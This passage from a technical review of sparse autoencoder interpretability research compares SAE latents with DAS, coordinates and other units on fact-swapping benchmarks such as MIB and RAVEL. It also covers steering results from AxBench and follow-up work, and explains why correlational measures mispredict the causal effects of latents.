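| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | SAE latents | Principal components | Whole vector |
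|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy: letter | Gemma 2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 78 (98) | 63 (100) |
| ARC Easy: position | Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 64 (81) | 43 (74) |
| ARC Easy: letter | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 84 (100) | 68 (100) |
| ARC Easy: position | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 72 (83) | 47 (72) |
| MCQA: letter | Gemma 2 2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 57 (96) | 61 (100) |
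| MCQA: position | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 52 (81) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA: letter | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 65 (99) | 77 (100) |
| MCQA: position | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 53 (74) | 46 (68) |
| Addition: carry | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition: carry | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 37 (56) | 35 (45) |
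| RAVEL: continent | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 63 (70) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 47 (53) | 49 (57) |
| RAVEL: language | Gemma 2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 50 (56) | 45 (56) |
| RAVEL: continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 62 (74) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 48 (54) | 47 (53) |
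| RAVEL: language | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 53 (57) | 47 (57) |

Averaged over layers, SAE latents scored below coordinates in all 16 rows, by about 10 points on the multiple-choice tasks and 3 on RAVEL. At the best layer, SAE latents scored higher than coordinates in three rows, by one point each. In Mueller and colleagues' own averages, the latents beat principal components in 10 of the 16 rows, so their description of SAE latents as the worst option apart from swapping the whole vector is too harsh.

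MIB's best-known finding is that SAE features are no better than neurons. MIB uses "neurons" to mean single coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and there is little reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything.

Coordinates can do well in this test even if no single coordinate represents the fact, because the mask may select many that carry it jointly. Coordinates also describe the activation exactly, whereas an SAE only approximates it. The result shows that SAE latents had no advantage over coordinates for locating these variables, but it doesn't show that coordinates are good units for a person to interpret.

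### Reasons for a low score

A swap can fail even when the SAE is not at fault. Researchers have to specify the variable they are testing in advance, and the model may not use it. On addition, every method scored at chance with Gemma 2, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no "carry the one" variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. Makelov and colleagues likewise warn that researchers who build tests on human categories could overlook a useful dictionary whose features don't match those categories.

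A model may also use two facts without storing them separately. If it works out a city's continent from its country, changing the country will change both, and even perfect country latents will fail the isolation test. In Llama 2, country and language remained entangled under all five supervised methods Huang and colleagues tried, as did latitude and longitude. Isolation also depends on the layer. For country, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 under the best DAS method.

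DAS helps show whether a failed swap is due to the SAE or to the model's activations. If DAS can't separate two facts either, the failure isn't evidence against the SAE. But DAS did separate country from continent in GPT-2 small, with a score of about 95%, so the four SAEs tested there missed a distinction that was present in the activations.

A high score also wouldn't show that any single latent represents the fact being swapped. For the country test at layer 1, the mask on the OpenAI SAE copied about 70% of the active latents. Even if such a swap worked perfectly, it would show only that the latents can be divided into a group that carries the country and a group that doesn't.

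Another possible explanation is the training data. Most public SAEs are trained on general text, where any particular set of facts is rare, so they may have few latents for those facts. Makelov and colleagues found some support for this, since training SAEs on the task made edits sparser. But those SAEs still fell short of the supervised dictionary, and the SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained on sentences about the relevant entities also did poorly.

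### Where scores stand in 2026

Most recent results use the version of RAVEL in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples, using half to train it to change the target attribute and half to train it to preserve the others. They test three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. As a ceiling, they use the score of DAS combined with a learned mask, which is 0.87.

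Matryoshka SAEs did best among the designs they compared. These contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so broad concepts are more likely to keep their own latents. Scores also tended to rise with the number of active latents, even above 400, when the usual range is 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent. If so, the sparsity people use to make latents readable would also make it harder to change one concept without changing others.

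They left out the reconstruction error because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. The score probably dropped because the error contains whatever the SAE missed about the original city, so adding it back would restore some of "France" after the swap had put in "Japan".

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a score of 0.706 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, a little over halfway from the 0.5 of a useless edit to the ceiling of 0.87. Across five random seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.001 for the overall score but 0.019 for the cause score. Isolation must therefore have fallen by about as much as cause rose, which suggests that each mask balanced the two differently. With one run each, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.075 in cause to be told apart reliably, but by only 0.004 in overall score.

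*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar scores, about 0.72 to 0.74 for a BatchTopK SAE with at least 160 active latents, but SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored almost as high. Scores from SAEBench and MIB aren't directly comparable. On MIB's RAVEL questions, Gemma Scope SAEs averaged only 49% to 64% across layers and scored 56% to 72% at the best layer.

Better training seems to help. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, which replaces the usual single-pass encoder with a procedure that adjusts the latents over repeated steps. Once one latent accounts for part of the activation, others with overlapping directions weaken. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND beat every SAE in the comparison on RAVEL. It kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents,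 while the others largely leveled off. So at least some of the earlier failures came from how SAEs find their latents, not from the idea of a sparse dictionary.

Other improvements to SAEs don't necessarily make their latents easier to swap. *C²R* (2026) introduced a training penalty that reduces two known faults: splitting, where one concept is spread over several latents, and absorption, where a more specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. An SAE trained with this penalty scored about the same on RAVEL as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

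*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought large gains on MIB. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activation space into regions, each with its own small subspace, and tested these units on MIB's RAVEL and MCQA tasks. The units outperformed SAEs, beat the coordinate mask on five of eight tasks and often came close to DAS. Like SAE latents, the regions are learned without labels, so the lack of supervision can't fully explain why SAEs trail raw coordinates.

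## Can SAE latents steer what a model writes?

Steering is an easier test than swapping one fact between inputs because the latent only has to bring a concept into the text, and it hardly matters if related concepts also appear. Much of the early hope for SAEs came from one success of this kind. For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model would suggest spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

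The demonstration showed that steering with an SAE can work. But it used one latent out of millions, and the model mentioned the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. It also didn't include a comparison with simply prompting the model to talk about the bridge. A practical steering method has to work for whatever concept the user names, and the model still has to answer the question in readable prose. SAEs did badly by that standard in the first large test. Later work has made up much of the shortfall by choosing latents differently, although prompting still works better.

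### How AxBench scores steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such labels, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. Language models had written most of the labels. A typical one is "References to rental services and associated equipment".

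Steering meant adding the latent's decoder direction to the activation, multiplied by the latent's highest recorded strength and by a steering factor. For each concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection, at each of 14 factors. The responses to five of the instructions determined the best factor for that concept, and the other five tested it.

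GPT-4o mini acted as the judge. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

In one example, a prompt told the model to include positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and the model explained natural selection by comparing nature to a master sculptor. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two ratings, so the overall score is 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model gets no credit for a fluent answer that ignores the concept or for repeating the concept's name over and over.

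The competing methods were these:

- **Prompting:** another language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction.
- **LoRA (low-rank adaptation):** a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights, here on responses that contain the concept.
- **Difference in means:** the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The result is a direction to add, just like a decoder direction.
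- **ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning):** a new method that learns one direction per concept. Training rewards the direction both for detecting the concept and for making responses that contain it more likely.

Most of these methods had 144 labeled examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The table shows average scores over the four layers. It also shows how well each method detects the concept in a text, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

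| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets for three ratings of 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least five in six of the SAE-steered answers got a zero for at least one of concept, instruction and fluency. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction and scored more than three times as high, so single directions can steer better than this, and the SAEs mostly supplied the wrong ones.

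### Better detection without better steering

One explanation is that the labels were wrong. If the latent labeled "rental services" responds to something else, steering with it will fail. Wu and colleagues accept that this is part of the problem, since the labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

They also tested this by using the labeled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, whatever its label. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods, so the latents chosen by their original labels had often been poor detectors. Yet the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worse than the SAEs. This fits the earlier point that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it.

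Anthropic's use of clamping in the Golden Gate demonstration doesn't explain the gap in results either. When Wu and colleagues clamped latents instead of adding them, the average fell to 0.088. Clamping's disadvantage was much smaller on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one, so it may do better on larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Latents that detect and latents that write

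Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to a concept in the text the model is reading, while others mainly make the model write about that concept. Steering needs the second kind, but choosing latents by what activates them favors the first.

To tell them apart, they start with a list of the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction most favors. They get it with the logit lens, a technique that compares a direction with the model's output vectors as if no layers came in between. A latent's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that are also on its list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", steer strongly with the latent, and look at the best-ranked token on the list:

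P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

The vocabulary is very large, so the factor in parentheses is close to 1 for any likely token. This makes the output score roughly the probability that steering adds to the best token on the list.

In one example, a latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it has no visible effect at moderate strength. At high strength, the model writes "school" repeatedly, as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent in layer 22, by contrast, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it makes the model continue "She saw" by describing a girl with messy hair.

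Few latents score high on both measures. In the two Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores, and those in the last third have high output scores. Latents in the layers between usually score low on both.

When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of tokens from a latent's token list that appeared in a short steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular because it uses the same list to select latents and to measure success. AxBench is a fairer test because its judge checks the text for the concept named in the latent's label.

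On AxBench's concepts for the 9-billion-parameter model, removing latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1, a supervised method, had scored 0.630 and 0.401 at those layers in AxBench. Arad and colleagues conclude that well-chosen latents are competitive with supervised methods, and describe the improvement as two- to threefold.

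That figure compares their filtered latents with AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered latents already scored far higher than AxBench's, and filtering raised those scores by 86% and 21%. The rest of the difference must come from how the test was run. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages.

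Averaging the ratings before taking their harmonic mean, rather than after, can more than double the score. Suppose all five answers are fluent and relevant, but only one includes the concept. Scored one by one, they get 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.4. Averaging the ratings first gives 0.4 for the concept and 2 each for fluency and relevance, and the harmonic mean of these is 0.86. Averaging first never lowers the score, so comparing these results with AxBench's scores for other methods favors the SAEs.

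Each concept in AxBench belongs to one latent, so when the filter drops a weak latent, it also drops that latent's concept from the average, while ReFT-r1's average covers all 500 concepts. The result shows that a test that takes little compute can predict which latents will steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for every concept someone might ask for.

### Letting tagged posts choose the latents

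Jørgensen and Hansen changed both the latents and the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". To test a latent against a tag, they predicted the tag for every post where the latent fired on more than a threshold share of the tokens. They scored these predictions against the real tags, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, considering only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score of at least 0.001.

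Steering Gemma 2 9B with these pairs came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, though prompting scored higher. On the concept rating alone, steering scored almost as high as prompting. For example, with the "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

This is a real improvement, but the score can't be compared directly with LoRA's. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, many of them obscure, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retrain LoRA on the tags. Prompting did better on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, probably because simple tags make clearer prompts, so LoRA might well have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also acknowledge that tags with at least 50 posts are probably popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to learn. AxBench tests whether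 we can steer towards a given concept, whereas their method looks for the concepts the SAE represents best.

They also attribute the difference, incorrectly, to AxBench using one steering strength for all latents, while they chose a strength for each latent separately. Wu and colleagues state that they chose AxBench's factor "independently for every concept", and they plot how the chosen factors vary. They mention a single constant factor only for an earlier step, tuning the training settings of some methods, which may have caused the confusion.

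Jørgensen and Hansen chose steering strengths more carefully than AxBench did. They used 20 instructions per latent and repeatedly split them into one part for choosing the strength and another for testing it. AxBench picked the best of 14 strengths from only five answers at each. Most SAE answers scored zero, so that choice must have been noisy, and AxBench probably tested some latents at a poor strength.

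They also tuned their selection procedure by hand to get better concept ratings, using layer 32 and seven of the forums. They kept layer 17 and the other four forums out of the tuning, which gives some protection against overfitting. However, the same procedure didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so the success may depend on the model or its SAEs.

Easier labels can't be the whole explanation, however, because the chosen latents still steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia labels for both groups. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. So choosing latents by what they detect did help here, although it hadn't in AxBench.

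Two differences between the procedures might explain this. AxBench took the best detector for every concept, however poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches overall. AxBench also judged a latent by its highest activation in a text, so a latent that fires on one characteristic word could be selected. Jørgensen and Hansen instead measured the share of tokens on which a latent fired, which favors latents that stay active throughout a discussion of the topic. Those latents seem more likely to make the model write about the topic. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

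Even a good ranking of latents may leave out useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that ranking latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behavior, then steering with the top few, was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's direction for the behavior tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that one concept is often split over several latents and that steering should include more of them.

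### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

SAEs chosen for their readable latents would be more useful if those latents also steered the model well. To test whether they do, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's score for how well a latent's label predicts where it activates. They measured steering by applying AxBench's procedure to 100 labeled latents from each SAE.

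Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no sign of it among SAEs with 520 or 820 active latents. People mostly use SAEs with fewer than 200 active latents, so the overall figure may understate how useful interpretability is as a guide to steering in practice.

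Wang and colleagues then selected latents by their effect on the model's confidence. They measured confidence as the negative logarithm of the probability of the most likely next token. For example, if amplifying a latent raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the measure falls from 0.69 to 0.11. They ranked latents by the size of the change, whether up or down, tested subsets of the ranking, and kept the subset that steered best for each SAE.

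| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both kinds of selection helped on all three models. Wang and colleagues report that their measure beat the output score by 52.5%, but this figure is the difference between two percentage gains over no selection. Comparing the scores directly gives advantages of 41%, 37% and 13%. Keeping the best of several subsets also inflates the result, because the best subset scores highest partly by luck.

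The new measure does not depend on the latent's label or on which tokens become more likely. Selecting latents by it still improves steering towards the labeled concept, which suggests that many latents fail because they barely affect the output. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

An SAE's interpretability score is therefore a poor predictor of how well its best steering latents will work. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better.

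### What steering can tell us about a latent's meaning

A latent can respond to one thing and make the model write about another. Arad and colleagues found a latent that fires on "contact" and makes the model write about "lenses". A steering test would make the label "contact" look wrong, although it describes what the latent detects quite well. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering confirms a latent's true label, because a label that merely reflected quirks of one dataset would be unlikely to predict what the model writes. This is a good argument when the label describes the latent's effect.

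Wu and colleagues steered with a latent labeled as positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and asked the model to explain natural selection. The answer began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and went on to praise the enthusiasm of everyone who took part. The answer is positive, but the latent seems to produce something more specific, an upbeat report on an event. A judge who only checks for positive sentiment would miss this. The judge can also score an answer too low. Jørgensen and Hansen report that when a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the output got zero for the concept.

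Steering also reveals little about a latent's ordinary activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time when the Golden Gate latent fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The latent's label and the steering demonstration both rest on strong activations, so neither shows what the latent does at lower ones.

Successful steering also doesn't show that the model uses the direction on its own. ReFT-r1's directions steer far better than AxBench's SAE latents, but they were trained to steer, and the model may never use them otherwise. In late layers, adding a direction can make the model produce a word just because the direction is close to that word's output vector. This may be nearly all the "hair" latent does.

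## Why does a latent's activity predict its effect so poorly?

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every text in a dataset: (1, 1) on the first text, (2, 2) on the second and (3, 3) on the third. The model's output is the first coordinate, while an SAE latent reads and writes the second. The latent's strength and the output are both 1, 2 and 3 on these texts, so they correlate perfectly. But ablating the latent on the third text changes the activation from (3, 3) to (3, 0), which leaves the output at 3.

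This latent would rank first if latents were ranked by how closely their activity tracks the output. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research often makes this mistake, using correlations to support claims about the effects of interventions. They compare it to studying two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal which one it is, but bringing a magnet near them will.

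### What ordinary text leaves open

More texts of the same kind wouldn't help. Imagine a whole family of models with the output

x₁ + t(x₂ − x₁)

where each model has its own value of t. On every text in the dataset, x₂ equals x₁, so the second term vanishes and all the models give the same output. But adding 1 to the second coordinate changes the output by t, which could be 0, 5 or −5. No statistic computed from these texts can tell the models apart.

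Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let V contain every direction in which the activations differ between texts, and all combinations of those directions. In the example, V is the line through (1, 1). If an intervention's average edit doesn't lie entirely within V, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The result covers correlations, rank tests, differences in means and probe coefficients, since researchers compute these from activations and outputs alone.

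This matters less the more of the space V fills. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in each test group. Eleven activations can differ in at most ten independent directions out of thousands, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. The theorem would not apply to a sample that varied in every direction. It also treats the model as an unknown function to which any linear term could be added, but someone with the model's weights can calculate what a small edit does.

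### Three sources of error

That calculation uses the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. One backward pass through the model, the same procedure that training uses, gives the gradient for a prompt. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as the average, over prompts, of the edit Δ times the gradient g:

α = average of Δ · g

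They compare it with the prediction of a linear probe. The probe reads each activation along the latent's direction and fits a straight line from that reading to the output. If the line has slope β and the edit changes the reading by a on average, the predicted change in the output is

ρ = aβ

The gap between the two splits exactly into three terms. Write ū for the average edit and γ for the average gradient. Write v for how the whole activation tends to change, from prompt to prompt, when the reading rises by one unit. Then

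ρ − α = a(β − v·γ) + (av − ū)·γ − average of (Δ − ū)·(g − γ)

The **Stein residual**, a(β − v·γ), appears when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose the activation is either −1 or 1 and the output is its cube. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both. The probe therefore understates the effect of a small push by a factor of three.

The **omitted-variable term**, (av − ū)·γ, accounts for the whole gap in the opening example. Across the texts, a rise in the second coordinate always comes with an equal rise in the first, so v is (1, 1). Steering with the latent moves only the second coordinate, so ū is (0, 1). The probe therefore attributes the first coordinate's effect to the latent. In a language model, the part that steering misses may be at another token position or in another latent for the same concept.

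The **edit–gradient covariance**, the average of (Δ − ū)·(g − γ), matters for ablation because the size of the edit varies with the latent's strength. For example, a latent might have strength 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, with the output equal to the strength squared, divided by 4. Ablation changes the latent only on the prompts where its strength is 2, and the output is more sensitive to it there. The attribution is −1, but the probe predicts −½. Latents fire rarely, so this covariance is often large. In the four SAEs that Guo and colleagues tested, it exceeded the product of the average edit and average gradient for 17% to 52% of ablations.

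In this last example, however, the probe is right. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest, an average change of −½. The attribution is twice too large because the curve is steeper at 2 than it is on average between 2 and 0. Gradients are exact only for very small edits, so experiments have to test whether they predict the effects of real interventions.

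### How large the gap is

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer of the residual stream. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, completing antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts, then used 1,755 others to measure the latents' effects on the log-probability of the correct answer.

For latents with large probe coefficients, the attribution matched the effect of a small steering push almost exactly, but the probe coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. For latents chosen by FDFI, which ranks latents by their importance for predicting the output, the coefficient was still roughly 20 to 35 times the attribution.

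They then ablated one latent at a time. The table shows how often each prediction had the same sign as the measured effect, and how well the two correlated within a task.

| Model | Sign agreement: gradient | Sign agreement: probe | Correlation: gradient | Correlation: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
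| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's 17% to 35% agreement is lower than a coin toss would give, partly because of the scoring. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change when the latent is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count that as a disagreement. They also tried probes that average the reading over all positions, which almost never predict zero change. These probes' predictions still had the opposite sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases and were typically 3 to 18 times larger.

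In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first, of the 39 it selected for the task, raised the probability only to 35.3%. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to beat FDFI on the task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

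### Cues that accompany a concept

Omitted variables are especially likely with abstract concepts, because texts that share a concept also tend to share wording. Written-out reasoning, for example, is full of phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so a latent that responds to those phrases will separate reasoning from other text very well.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether supposed reasoning latents are of this kind. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into the web text, sometimes along with the words that usually precede them. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active.

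Those percentages include weak responses, and Ma and colleagues counted each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens. Even so, inserting a few tokens had a large effect, by the usual statistical convention, on between 23% and 66% of latents in the three main models.

For each latent that didn't respond, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what the latent detects. It then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the latent and paraphrased reasoning that should not. None of the 248 latents tested this way passed as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to the formal style of a textbook problem. The standard is very strict, and latents for simpler concepts might fail it too, since the Arabic latent described earlier doesn't activate on some Arabic text. The results also don't rule out a representation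 of reasoning spread over many latents.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favor such cues. Suppose the activation on reasoning text contains a cue of strength 1 along one direction. Another part of the activation, with about the same total length, represents the reasoning itself. It is spread over 100 perpendicular directions in a different mixture each time, so the typical strength along each direction is only 0.1. With perpendicular directions, an L1 penalty lowers every strength by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but only about 0.3% of the other strengths remain nonzero. The argument depends on reasoning being spread out like this, because a reasoning feature with one strong direction would survive as easily as the cue.

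Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of the three top-ranked latents, at twice the latent's maximum strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent, 20.2% with another and 33.3% with the third. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but the drop to 13.6% is very large and leaves accuracy well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. At least one of these latents clearly affects the output, though not by improving the reasoning.

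### Active latents without effects, and the reverse

In an earlier study, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found latents that fired in convincing patterns but had no visible effect. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages whose generating rules are known exactly. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, so a model has to track how many more expressions it needs to finish. An SAE on the first layer had a latent that fired exactly when one more expression was needed.

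If the model used this latent to count, forcing it on or off should make the model stop too early or too late. Menon and colleagues fixed it at zero, its maximum and minus its maximum. In all four examples they report, the model still wrote the right number of expressions, from one to eight. Fixing a latent for adjectives in a simple English grammar likewise had almost no effect on the proportion of adjectives. The first model must keep a count somewhere, so its counting latent may be a copy that the output doesn't depend on, like the second coordinate in the opening example.

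Menon and colleagues concluded that SAE training should reward causal effects directly. They added a loss term to do this, and the resulting latents often changed the output in the expected way. They present this as a proof of concept for small artificial languages.

A latent can also have the right decoder direction but fail to fire when its feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy network that compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and stored 22 of them well. For each of those 22, Bal found the SAE latent with the closest decoder direction, presented the feature by itself, and ablated the latent. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 latents (77%) never fired for their feature, so ablating them did nothing.

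According to Bal's abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed the recovery test were inert, but only one of the 17 latents behind that figure met the paper's own standard for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. A later run with tighter control of randomness gives a better estimate. In that run, 3 of 18 recovered features had inert latents in the poor SAE, and 2 of 22 did in a good one. Of the seven concepts recovered by a public SAE for GPT-2 small, one had an inert latent.

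The two cases in the good SAE had nearly perfect matches, with cosines above 0.999. Both involved a pair of features stored in opposite directions, as in the toy models of superposition described earlier. Suppose the first feature points along (1, 0) and the second along (−1, 0). A latent that reads along (1, 0) fires for the first feature, but the second gives a negative reading, which the encoder sets to zero. Bal's matching procedure ignores signs, so it counts this latent as a match for both. A procedure that checked signs wouldn't have counted the second feature as recovered. But setting the latent to a negative value produces the second feature, so a latent can have an effect on a feature it doesn't fire for.

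### Ablating latents for single words

Latents tied to a single token should be the easiest to test, since the label and the expected effect concern the same token. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) picked latents whose decoder direction was close to a single token's embedding. They ablated each one wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in that token's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. For comparison, they ablated other latents with similar average strength.

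Ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. This is a much better result than the counting latent's, but many of the effects were small. For ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the token's odds by about 6%, and only 13% of these latents changed it by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, it fell by 0.52 on average.

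The result also depends partly on how Cho and colleagues chose the latents. In late layers, a latent may produce this result just because it is close to the token's output vector, as with the "hair" latent described earlier. They checked this by comparing the chosen latents with others that had similar alignment, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases. A more serious limitation is that these latents mostly fire on a token that has just appeared. A lower logit there means the model is less likely to repeat the token, which is weak evidence about whether it needs the latent to understand the word.

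The effect of ablating a latent also depends on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, but the early ablations did more to disrupt later layers. Someone who measured only the logit would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the early latents hardly matter.

### One latent, several effects

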